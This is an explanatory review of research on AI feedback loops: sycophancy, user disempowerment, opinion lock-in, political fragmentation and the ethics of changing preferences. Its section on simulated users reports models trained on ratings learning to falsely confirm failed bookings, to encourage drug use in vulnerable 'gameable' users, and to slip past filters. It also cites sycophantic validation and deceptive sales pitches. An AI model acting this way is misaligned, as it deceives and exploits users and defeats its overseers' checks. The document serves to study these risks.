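Anthropic has looked for similar patterns in real use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without researchers reading them. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions do not fit their own values. A single conversation rarely reveals what a person values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when the AI confirms a delusion or a user lets it make moral decisions for them.

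Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. When the AI risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so through sycophantic validation and rarely by making things up. Typically, users asked the AI to confirm a suspicion, received that confirmation and built on it.

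Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. Where the text showed signs of actual harm, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average, but those who had acted against their own values gave far fewer. Many of the latter expressed regret, for instance after sending a message that the AI had written for them. Ratings may therefore help a developer detect harm that users notice, but they can also reward harm that users don't recognise.

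These are correlations. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same message. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change the share that were disempowering. The model's scores therefore did not reflect users' apparent preference for such answers or counteract it.

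Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could produce this trend, but so could a change in who rates conversations or users' growing willingness to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

In the GPT-4o episode, training on ratings made a model more agreeable. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that such training can also teach a model to deceive. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the researchers collected conversations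 with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the answers rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error, and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. In another, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to give it. It also came to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the drawbacks when users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as starting to smoke. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and also emerged when the researchers repeated it with larger models from Google's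 Gemma family.

Not everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. When just 2% were gameable, the model still learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's average rating by 0.5 points and lowers anyone else's by the same amount. Encouraging everybody would then lower the overall average by 0.48 points, while encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 0.01 points. That gain is small, but no lower ratings from other users offset it, so training can still produce the behaviour. A company that looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

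The model identified gameable users from descriptions of their character, some of which labelled them gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged without such explicit labels. A real chatbot might find similar cues in a user's earlier messages or in its stored memory of the user.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without this extra training, those tests often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filter stopped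 the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less able to detect.

Williams and colleagues also asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone.

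### Competing for an audience

Companies may also use language models to win over customers or voters who never asked for advice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between competing texts, and El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

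The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above a 50% win rate in direct contests with the untrained model, so the "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests. The sales figures combine results from two training methods, and the election figures combine results from two models. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model.

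The following table uses text feedback throughout, so that each gain is paired with the harm from the same training run. The harm measured is product misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harmful texts before training | Harmful texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
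| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in most cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as "silicone", although the product description did not mention that material. But harm and success did not always increase together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, while Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation.

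El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for sales. The check does not show that the misleading claims caused this preference.

### When changing users is rewarded

In most of these experiments, the model adapts to what its audience already approves of. A system could also gain by changing its users to make them easier to satisfy later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when training would lead a system to do this. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes, by altering people's interests or which people use it. They call an incentive for such a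 change hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, however well trained.

In one test, the system can give up half a point in each round to gain a full point in the next. A chatbot might make a similar trade by giving an answer that pleases a user slightly less today but makes them easier to please tomorrow. A system trained only on its immediate score has no reason to make this trade, and systems trained in the ordinary way passed the test by almost never making it.

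The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, and with large populations the systems often learned to invest. This method trains many copies of a system side by side, regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, and slightly varies their settings. Each copy still learned only from its immediate score, but copies that happened to invest scored higher later, so the selection favoured them. Q-learning, a different learning method, sometimes produced the same behaviour without any selection between copies.

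Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topic it placed at the top, and used it more when they liked the top article and less when they didn't. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker systems did not seem able to exploit the incentive.

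A company makes a similar selection when it trains several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best A/B test results. If a version makes users easier to please within the test period, the company will tend to keep it, even if nobody intended to reward that effect. Longer tests can reward more of these effects, so they are not automatically safer.

To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved each system between separate copies of the environment, so that another system would benefit from its investment. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender. They also caution against training a system to keep people's preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

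### What simulated users leave open

Simulations can't show how many real users would give the feedback the researchers assumed. The finding about 2% of users is worrying if at least that many real users reward harmful encouragement, but Williams and colleagues argue only that some such minority is plausible. Real ratings are also much rarer than simulated ones. At Meta, only about one message in a thousand received a heart reaction, so a small group of vulnerable users might provide too few ratings for training to pick out.

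The simulated conversations also ended after one or two exchanges, so they leave out how users react to the consequences. A real traveller who finds at the airport that her booking never existed will complain, stop using the chatbot or warn other people, and a developer that collects this later feedback could train the chatbot not to lie this way. But the simulations also leave out users who slowly come to depend on a chatbot, and who may give it better ratings over time.

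Williams and colleagues did not test their models on people because of cost and ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from human evaluators led models to make wrong answers more convincing. This supports the idea that real feedback can reward deception, but the study covered factual and programming questions, not advice about drugs or relationships.

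### How sycophantic current models are

Some recent models show almost no sycophancy on simple tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), the sycophancy rate was 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompt and test, including all those for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The samples were very small, and the paper treats the tests as too easy for these models. But social sycophancy was still present when Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Under ordinary step-by-step prompting, it accepted the poster's framing half the time.

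Newer models are not always less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses that three generations of Google's Gemini models gave to prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, both near the low end of a scale from 1 to 5, but the generation between them did markedly worse. The scores show no lasting improvement, although the models became more capable.

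Such figures are hard to compare across papers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's measured sycophancy can change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Most tests also rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against people's judgments of what counts as flattery.

Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. A test that counts only unwarranted agreement would not detect these responses, so a chatbot that told the jobseeker her letter was bad, however good it was, would get a perfect score.

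## Whole populations: opinions that converge, harden or split

When many people use the same few chatbots, small effects on individuals can add up to a change in the whole population. Homogenisation means people, or the things they produce, become more alike. Lock-in means a belief or value has become dominant and hard to dislodge, even by good evidence. Fragmentation means groups, and the models they use, drift apart from one another.

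Opinion in a town arguing about a congestion charge could change in three ways. It has homogenised if residents' views used to range from hatred to enthusiasm and now cluster around lukewarm support. A belief has locked in if nearly everyone thinks the charge has cut traffic and keeps thinking so after traffic counts show otherwise. The town has fragmented if supporters and opponents use different chatbots that describe the charge in increasingly different ways. People who agree because of good evidence, and would change their minds if it changed, are not locked in. Outcomes can also combine, as when two camps are each uniform and closed to evidence.

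### Convergence through convenience

People's work can become more alike even if nobody's taste changes and the AI makes no mistakes. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) explains this with a mathematical model in which people accept imperfect output to save effort.

Each person has a preferred way of doing a task, which the model represents as a number θ. For a cover letter, θ could be how informal she wants it to be. Preferences follow a bell curve, here with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI knows this distribution but not what a particular user wants. She can tell it through longer prompts and corrections, but only approximately, and being more precise takes more effort. The AI then produces

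output = k × (the preference she conveyed) + (1 − k) × (the average preference)

where k is 0 if she conveys nothing and approaches 1 as she conveys her preference more precisely. She chooses the k that minimises

(1 − k)²θ² + k(1 − k) − (c/2) ln(1 − k)

The first two terms are the expected squared distance between the output and her preference. The last is a penalty for the effort of explaining herself, where c is the weight on effort. This penalty grows without limit as k approaches 1, so nobody conveys her taste perfectly. She can also do the task alone for a fixed penalty.

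With c = 1, the roughly 61% of people within 0.87 standard deviations of the average do best to say nothing and accept the default letter. A jobseeker who is one standard deviation more informal than average explains herself a little and gets, on average, a letter half a standard deviation from the default. One who is two standard deviations from average makes more effort and gets a letter about 1.57 standard deviations from the default. The letters that miss people's taste by most go to those just inside the 0.87 limit, for whom correcting the default isn't quite worth the effort.

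If the developer trains the next version on these letters, the AI will treat tastes as less varied than they are. It will pull every letter harder towards the average, so conveying an unusual taste will take more effort and more people will settle for the default. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI and no taste lies beyond some maximum distance from the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. This can't happen if there is no such maximum, because some people's tastes will always be unusual enough that they find it worth explaining what they want. Unlike model collapse, this process doesn't depend on training errors.

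Variety also survives if people can do the task without AI and without too much effort. In the simulations, the people with the most unusual tastes eventually stop using the AI, and their own work enters the next training set. The AI then serves them better, so they return, and variety rises and falls in cycles.

Reference data also help, as in Wei and colleagues' model of drifting preferences, but how much they help depends heavily on whose work they contain. In one simulation where people's preferences had a variance of 1, adding work by the 1% of people with the most unusual tastes to each training set kept the variance of outputs at 0.57. Adding work by the 50% of people closest to the average kept it at only 0.05, because the AI was already producing similar work.

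Castro and colleagues' model holds tastes fixed, so it explains how cover letters could become more alike while applicants' tastes stay as varied as before. Researchers need to look at what people produce without AI to find out whether the people themselves change.

### Vocabulary as a tracer

Unscripted speech comes close, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into it. Chatbots also favour certain words, such as "delve", so heavily that researchers can look for those words at several points in the loop.

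Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether training on human feedback causes this. They had Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers, using both the base version and the Instruct version, which Meta had also trained on human preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51 times in the Instruct version's. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4 and 125.

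Meta had also trained the Instruct version in other ways, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer these words. They recruited participants in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. This slight preference gives such abstracts a lead of about 0.1 points under the formula that links ratings to sycophancy. Training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would then multiply the odds of producing them by 2.6.

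Abstracts containing "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, were an exception, winning only 46.6% of their comparisons. Participants may have recognised the word as typical of AI, though Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only afterwards.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words characteristic of ChatGPT in 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only episodes that sounded unscripted. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that were not characteristic of ChatGPT but had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this estimate. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT,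 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

Podcast guests could have picked up these words from articles or colleagues as well as from a chatbot. So Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI that said, for example, "mug" but never "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the AI. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the AI's vocabulary. Talking to a chatbot can therefore be enough to change a person's choice of words, at least for a few minutes.

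The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. By then, the press and social media had made "delve" known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Speakers may have avoided the word or come across it less often. If they avoided it, the assumption that people come to want more of whatever they see fails at least where they recognise the source.

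These studies examine how human feedback affects a model and how a model affects people's speech. Nobody has traced the words from podcasts back into a later model, though developers train on public text. Yakura and colleagues warn that human language can therefore no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. But the spread of a word is weak evidence about opinions, because a podcast guest can start saying "meticulous" without changing her mind about anything.

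### How a shared belief can lock in

Convergence is more worrying when people can no longer correct a shared mistake. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) work out when this would happen to a group of one AI model and N − 1 users.

The users and the AI are all trying to estimate the same quantity, such as how much a congestion charge reduces traffic. In every round, each user makes her own noisy observation and combines what she has seen so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines all the users' estimates. Both the users and the AI give more weight to more confident estimates, which is correct under Bayes' theorem when the sources are independent.

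These sources are not independent. Suppose a resident sees light traffic on Monday and tells the chatbot that the charge is working. After retraining, the chatbot tells her that the charge seems to be working, partly because of what she said. She takes this as confirmation, becomes more confident and tells the chatbot so, and her statement enters the next round of training as if it were new evidence. Monday's traffic has then counted twice towards both her opinion and the chatbot's answers, and it counts again with each further exchange.

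How far this goes depends on two levels of trust. λ₁ is the weight that training gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A value of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its stated confidence. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each user's confidence rises by λ₂. Each of the N − 1 users then passes back λ₁ times that amount, so the AI's confidence rises again by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The threshold for lock-in is

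(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 100 users and one AI, N is 101, so the group reaches the threshold when both levels of trust are 0.1. If both are 0.09, each exchange returns 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 of the extra confidence, and after ten exchanges 12% of it is left. If both are 0.11, each exchange returns 1.21 times as much, and after ten exchanges the extra confidence has grown almost sevenfold. New observations add to what people know at a steady rate, so above the threshold repetition outweighs them and late evidence has almost no influence.

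Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth at or below the threshold, and that the probability of this is zero above it. Their theorem does not give the size of the remaining error. With both levels of trust at 0.11, the equations imply that the error in the final estimate is typically only about 3% of the error in a single observation, because the estimate averages the early observations of 100 people. Lock-in is more harmful if those observations share a mistake, for example because everyone looked at the roads during the school holidays. It is also more harmful if the truth later changes, since the group would hardly notice.

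Having millions of users doesn't necessarily push a chatbot past the threshold, because the weight of each user's belief normally shrinks as the number of users grows. If the AI averages the beliefs of 100 users, λ₁ is 0.01 and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about trust in large groups. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities that AI models acquire independently of people, work against lock-in.

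### Looking for lock-in in simulations and real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in natural language, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people's initial opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, and the authority's only information was what the 100 believed. In each round, the authority summarised their beliefs, and they updated their own according to how much their instructions told them to trust it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. For instance, the average opinion on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring moved from near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 to around 0.9.

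The simulated people were copies of one language model with instructions to trust an authority, so their readiness to agree may reflect that model more than it reflects people. The simulation shows convergence, but it doesn't test whether new evidence would have corrected the shared belief, because the simulated people never received any.

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They scored the diversity of users' messages by how far apart the concepts in them were in the tree, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

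If retraining on recent human data narrows what people talk about, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version of the model replaces an old one. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend at a version change suggests that the new version contributed. Qiu and colleagues found a downward bend at all three version changes for which they had data.

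Other results are less consistent. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually, which helps rule out the possibility that new versions merely attracted different people. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

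Even a clear drop would not show that the feedback loop caused it. OpenAI may never have trained on these conversations, and Qiu and colleagues assume only that they resemble ChatGPT use in general. A new version can also change what people write by answering differently. If it interprets requests correctly the first time, for example, users have less to explain. What people ask about is also not the same as what they believe. A narrower range of topics could be an early sign of lock-in, but it could just as well result from people learning what a chatbot is good for.

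### Chatbots that follow their audiences

Qiu and colleagues assume that everybody uses the same AI, but people can choose between several. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how this choice could split a population. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different chatbots, and each developer trains on feedback from its own users, the chatbots will drift apart politically. The growing difference then gives people more reason to choose by party.

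In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and then chose which to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10 percentage points in an initial task and 20 points in a later one that paid people for accuracy. People returned 71% of the time to a model they had previously preferred.

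There are signs of similar sorting outside the laboratory. On X, people who ask Grok to check a fact are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite is true for Perplexity, another AI service. The choice matters because *@Grok Is This True?* reports that the two services agreed on only 52.6% of the posts both checked. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other false.

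Törnberg and colleagues used synthetic feedback to test whether an audience can change a model. They trained two copies of the same model on the same 500 survey questions. One copy received ratings from simulated users who were 90% Democrats, and the other from users who were 90% Republicans. Each simulated user preferred the available answer most popular with their party in real surveys. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. They repeated the procedure five times for each of three models.

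The copies chose different answers on 12% of the questions with Mistral-7B, 21% with GPT-OSS-20B and 41% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of these differences may be due to chance in training, because the researchers did not compare copies trained on the same audience. But in all 15 runs, the copy trained by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats. With Qwen, the difference extended to subjects left out of training, such as economic policy, though this was less consistent with the other two models.

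These percentages are not estimates for commercial chatbots. A 90/10 audience is far more partisan than the companion experiment suggests, and real Democrats often disagree with one another. The percentages also depend on the strength of training. With gentler training, copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions.

Törnberg and colleagues also tried replacing part of each partisan audience with simulated users drawn from the whole population.

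| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the two copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

They ran each condition only once, with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Another run with the same settings and fully separate audiences gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, so single results can vary by several points, but the fall to 3.8% is much larger. With full pooling, both copies learn from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% gives a rough idea of how much such copies differ by chance.

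Only a simulation joins these steps into a cycle. In it, 5,000 users with fixed political positions from −1 to 1 repeatedly choose among four models, preferring those closer to their own position. After each round, a model moves 5% of the way towards the average position of its users and 1% of the way back to neutral. If its users' average position stays at 0.32 (a 90/10 split), the model settles at about 0.27. If the pull back to neutral is 5% instead, the model settles at 0.16.

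With the weaker pull, models that began slightly to the left or right usually stayed on that side and moved further from the centre, and their audiences became more partisan. This largely stopped when the researchers shuffled the feedback at random between models. The simulated users switch chatbots but never change their views, so a population's information could fragment this way without anyone being persuaded. But the main simulation assumes that people are very sensitive to political differences between models, and Törnberg and colleagues find that the companion experiment is compatible with both growing and shrinking differences.

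No experiment has tested whether people would notice the differences that feedback creates and choose accordingly. Today's chatbots do differ politically, at least when pressed to choose. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes a test in which a research team called Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of 479 American elections. When the models picked a candidate from a major party, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92%. Convovo used the versions for software developers, and the ordinary chat apps refused to answer the same question. The test can't show where the difference comes from, since the companies that make the models also choose their training data and instructions.

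People can also receive different political information from the same chatbot. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions with memory on and off in the days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In the preliminary results, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on a scale from −3 to +3. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) finds that six assistants each respond differently to a user's stated political identity. Such fragmentation doesn't require retraining, and it is harder to notice because everyone appears to be using the same product.

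### Conditions that favour each outcome

A single shared model makes homogenisation more likely, because everyone who accepts the default gets the same one. It also makes lock-in easier, because more users repeat the same belief back to it. Dividing 100 users equally between two models halves the factor by which confidence grows in each exchange, so both levels of trust would have to reach about 0.14, instead of 0.1, for a belief to lock in. Trust might well rise that far if people trust a chatbot more because it shares their politics, and the result would be two camps, each closed to evidence.

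Having many AI models broadens the range of opinions people encounter only if the models differ. In tests on the Swedish election of 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took relatively similar positions on political proposals, while Grok differed from them on several proposals about migration, crime and gender. Someone who consulted the first four for a range of views would have got less variety than expected.

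Separate feedback makes fragmentation more likely, provided that audiences already differ and developers train strongly on what their users prefer. Pooled feedback keeps models similar by training them all towards the same preferences. If most people in the pool share a mistake, every model will learn it, and users who check one chatbot against another will find that the two agree. A developer who pools feedback to prevent fragmentation may therefore increase the risk of homogenisation.

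Independent evidence is the main protection against lock-in, but it is not always enough. In the equations by Qiu and colleagues, users keep making new observations in every round, but above the threshold repeated beliefs still outweigh them. Users or developers also have to stop counting a repeated belief as new evidence. A resident could ask the chatbot what its claim about traffic is based on, and a developer could give less weight to opinions from people who have already discussed the subject with its chatbot. In matters of taste, where there is no traffic counter to check, the closest thing to independent evidence is work by people who don't use the chatbot, especially those with unusual tastes.

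## When it is wrong for a system to change what people want

A system can satisfy people by giving them what they want, or by changing what they want to fit what it gives. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that changing the person sometimes seems morally right. A dancer whose injury has ended her career may be better off if a friend helps her to want a different one. But suppose a companion app leads a woman to prefer its conversation to her friends', and then supplies as much conversation as she likes. The app satisfies her new preferences, but she has lost evenings with friends that she valued under her old ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this kind of process "preference laundering", in which long use turns a system's objectives into its users' own wishes. It is hard to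 say which preferences we should judge a system by when it produced some of them itself.

Elster (1983) discusses an earlier version of this puzzle in *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls a preference that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox would do him no harm. Elster objects that if people adapt to anything, whatever we do will satisfy them, so their satisfaction is no guide to what we should do. He also appeals to the intuition that the fox would still have been better off with the grapes. Nobody arranged the fox's shortage, but a system trained on approval might cause people to adapt because their adapting raises its score.

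### The argument against changing people for approval

The argument against such loops has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards a system for its users' approval.
2. A system can raise approval by changing its users, without serving them any better.
3. The users have not agreed to this change.
4. Therefore, their later satisfaction does not justify the change.

The argument only requires approval to have some influence, so developers can't refute the first premise by pointing out that they also reward other things. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, even a small weight on approval changed the chatbot's behaviour. A better objection is that people mostly approve of what helps them, so rewarding approval usually does good. This is probably true of most conversations, but it doesn't apply to the cases the second premise describes.

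The second premise concerns what a system can do, and the best objection to it is that ordinary training may do little to encourage this behaviour. The systems that Krueger and colleagues trained in the ordinary way almost never gave up points now to gain more later. Nobody has shown a commercial chatbot changing its users' tastes and then learning from the result. The premise is therefore a good reason to look for such changes, but it does not by itself show that a particular product causes them.

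One objection to the third premise is that people choose to use these systems, and some want help to change. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017), 70% of about 200 people surveyed online said yes when asked whether they had any problem with self-control. A smoker who asks a chatbot to help him lose his taste for cigarettes has agreed to the change. But someone who accepts a privacy policy has agreed to let a company use their data, not to let it change what they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. This doesn't mean the other 82% consented, since the researchers were classifying what people said in their own words.

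Consent is also harder to give when the change is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea that some experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, both teach people what something is like and change their core preferences or goals. People could not have learned what it is like without the experience. Someone who has never had an AI companion may be unable to judge what having one would be like, or how much she would care about it afterwards. Her agreement would then be less informed than it seems, though the same is true of people who decide to have children.

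The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that satisfaction can justify a change only if the person agreed to it. This premise is the weakest part of the argument. Children don't agree to learn to read, and most are later glad that they did. Every preference also has causes, such as parents, friends, schools and advertisements. If an outside cause were enough to discredit a preference, we would also have to disregard the preferences people had before they used the system.

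Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that covert influence undermines a person's autonomy. He considers a person autonomous if she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. An influence is covert if it can explain someone's preference only while it remains hidden from her. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. A viewer who finds out may disown the desire, or she may find her own reasons for it, but then the pictures no longer fully explain it. By contrast, a violinist can know that her parents pushed her to practise and still love playing for the same reasons as before.

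On Colburn's account, an influence can be covert without a manipulator. Nobody tricked the fox into believing that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, yet he could not have gone on believing it if he had understood why he did. Training could likewise give a chatbot a covert influence on its users without anyone at the company intending it. The argument therefore shows only that later satisfaction does not justify a change by itself, though the way the change came about might.

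### Five standards and four cases

Four cases help test possible standards for when it is wrong to change what people want. A teacher has a student who finds poetry dull, and a year later the student loves it. A chatbot shows a man evidence against his belief that the moon landings were staged, and he gives the belief up. A woman who uses a companion app comes to prefer it to her friends and says she is happy. A man joins a social network for local news, gets a feed full of angry posts, and comes to want those instead.

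| Standard | Teacher | Chatbot and conspiracy theory | Companion app | Outrage feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences, before the change | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Later preferences | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Preferences without the system | Wrong | Wrong, unless he would have changed his mind anyway | Wrong, unless she would have drifted from her friends anyway | Wrong, unless he would have grown angrier anyway |
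| Endorsement on reflection | Acceptable | Acceptable | Uncertain | Probably wrong |
| Fairness of the process | Acceptable | Acceptable if the evidence is honest | Depends on how the app keeps her | Wrong if the selection exploits his anger without his knowledge |

**Present preferences** are a good standard when a system only helps people get what they already want. Sunstein compares this to satellite navigation, which finds the route but leaves the destination to the driver. He also gives the example of a patient who wants to take his medicine but forgets, and is grateful for his doctor's text messages. The standard works less well for the student who wanted to skip poetry and the man who wanted the chatbot to agree with him. If we reply that the man also wanted to believe what is true, and that the chatbot served this deeper preference, we have to decide which of his preferences matters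 more, and the standard gives us no way to do that.

Judging a change by people's **later preferences** has the opposite fault, because the change may have created those preferences. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, when they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein accepts that this criterion gives no single answer when the nudge creates the preference. In his example, Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan and she prefers it, but she would have preferred an expensive one if she had been enrolled in that instead. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, the economist Robert Sugden objects that, on this reading, any nudge that changes a person's decision can be said to make him better off. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein,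 2025) finds the same problem with life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they choose.

Sunstein replies that the criterion still rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria steers a customer towards salad and she dislikes it, the nudge has failed. The criterion is a weaker safeguard against a system trained on approval, because training tends to keep only the changes that people come to like.

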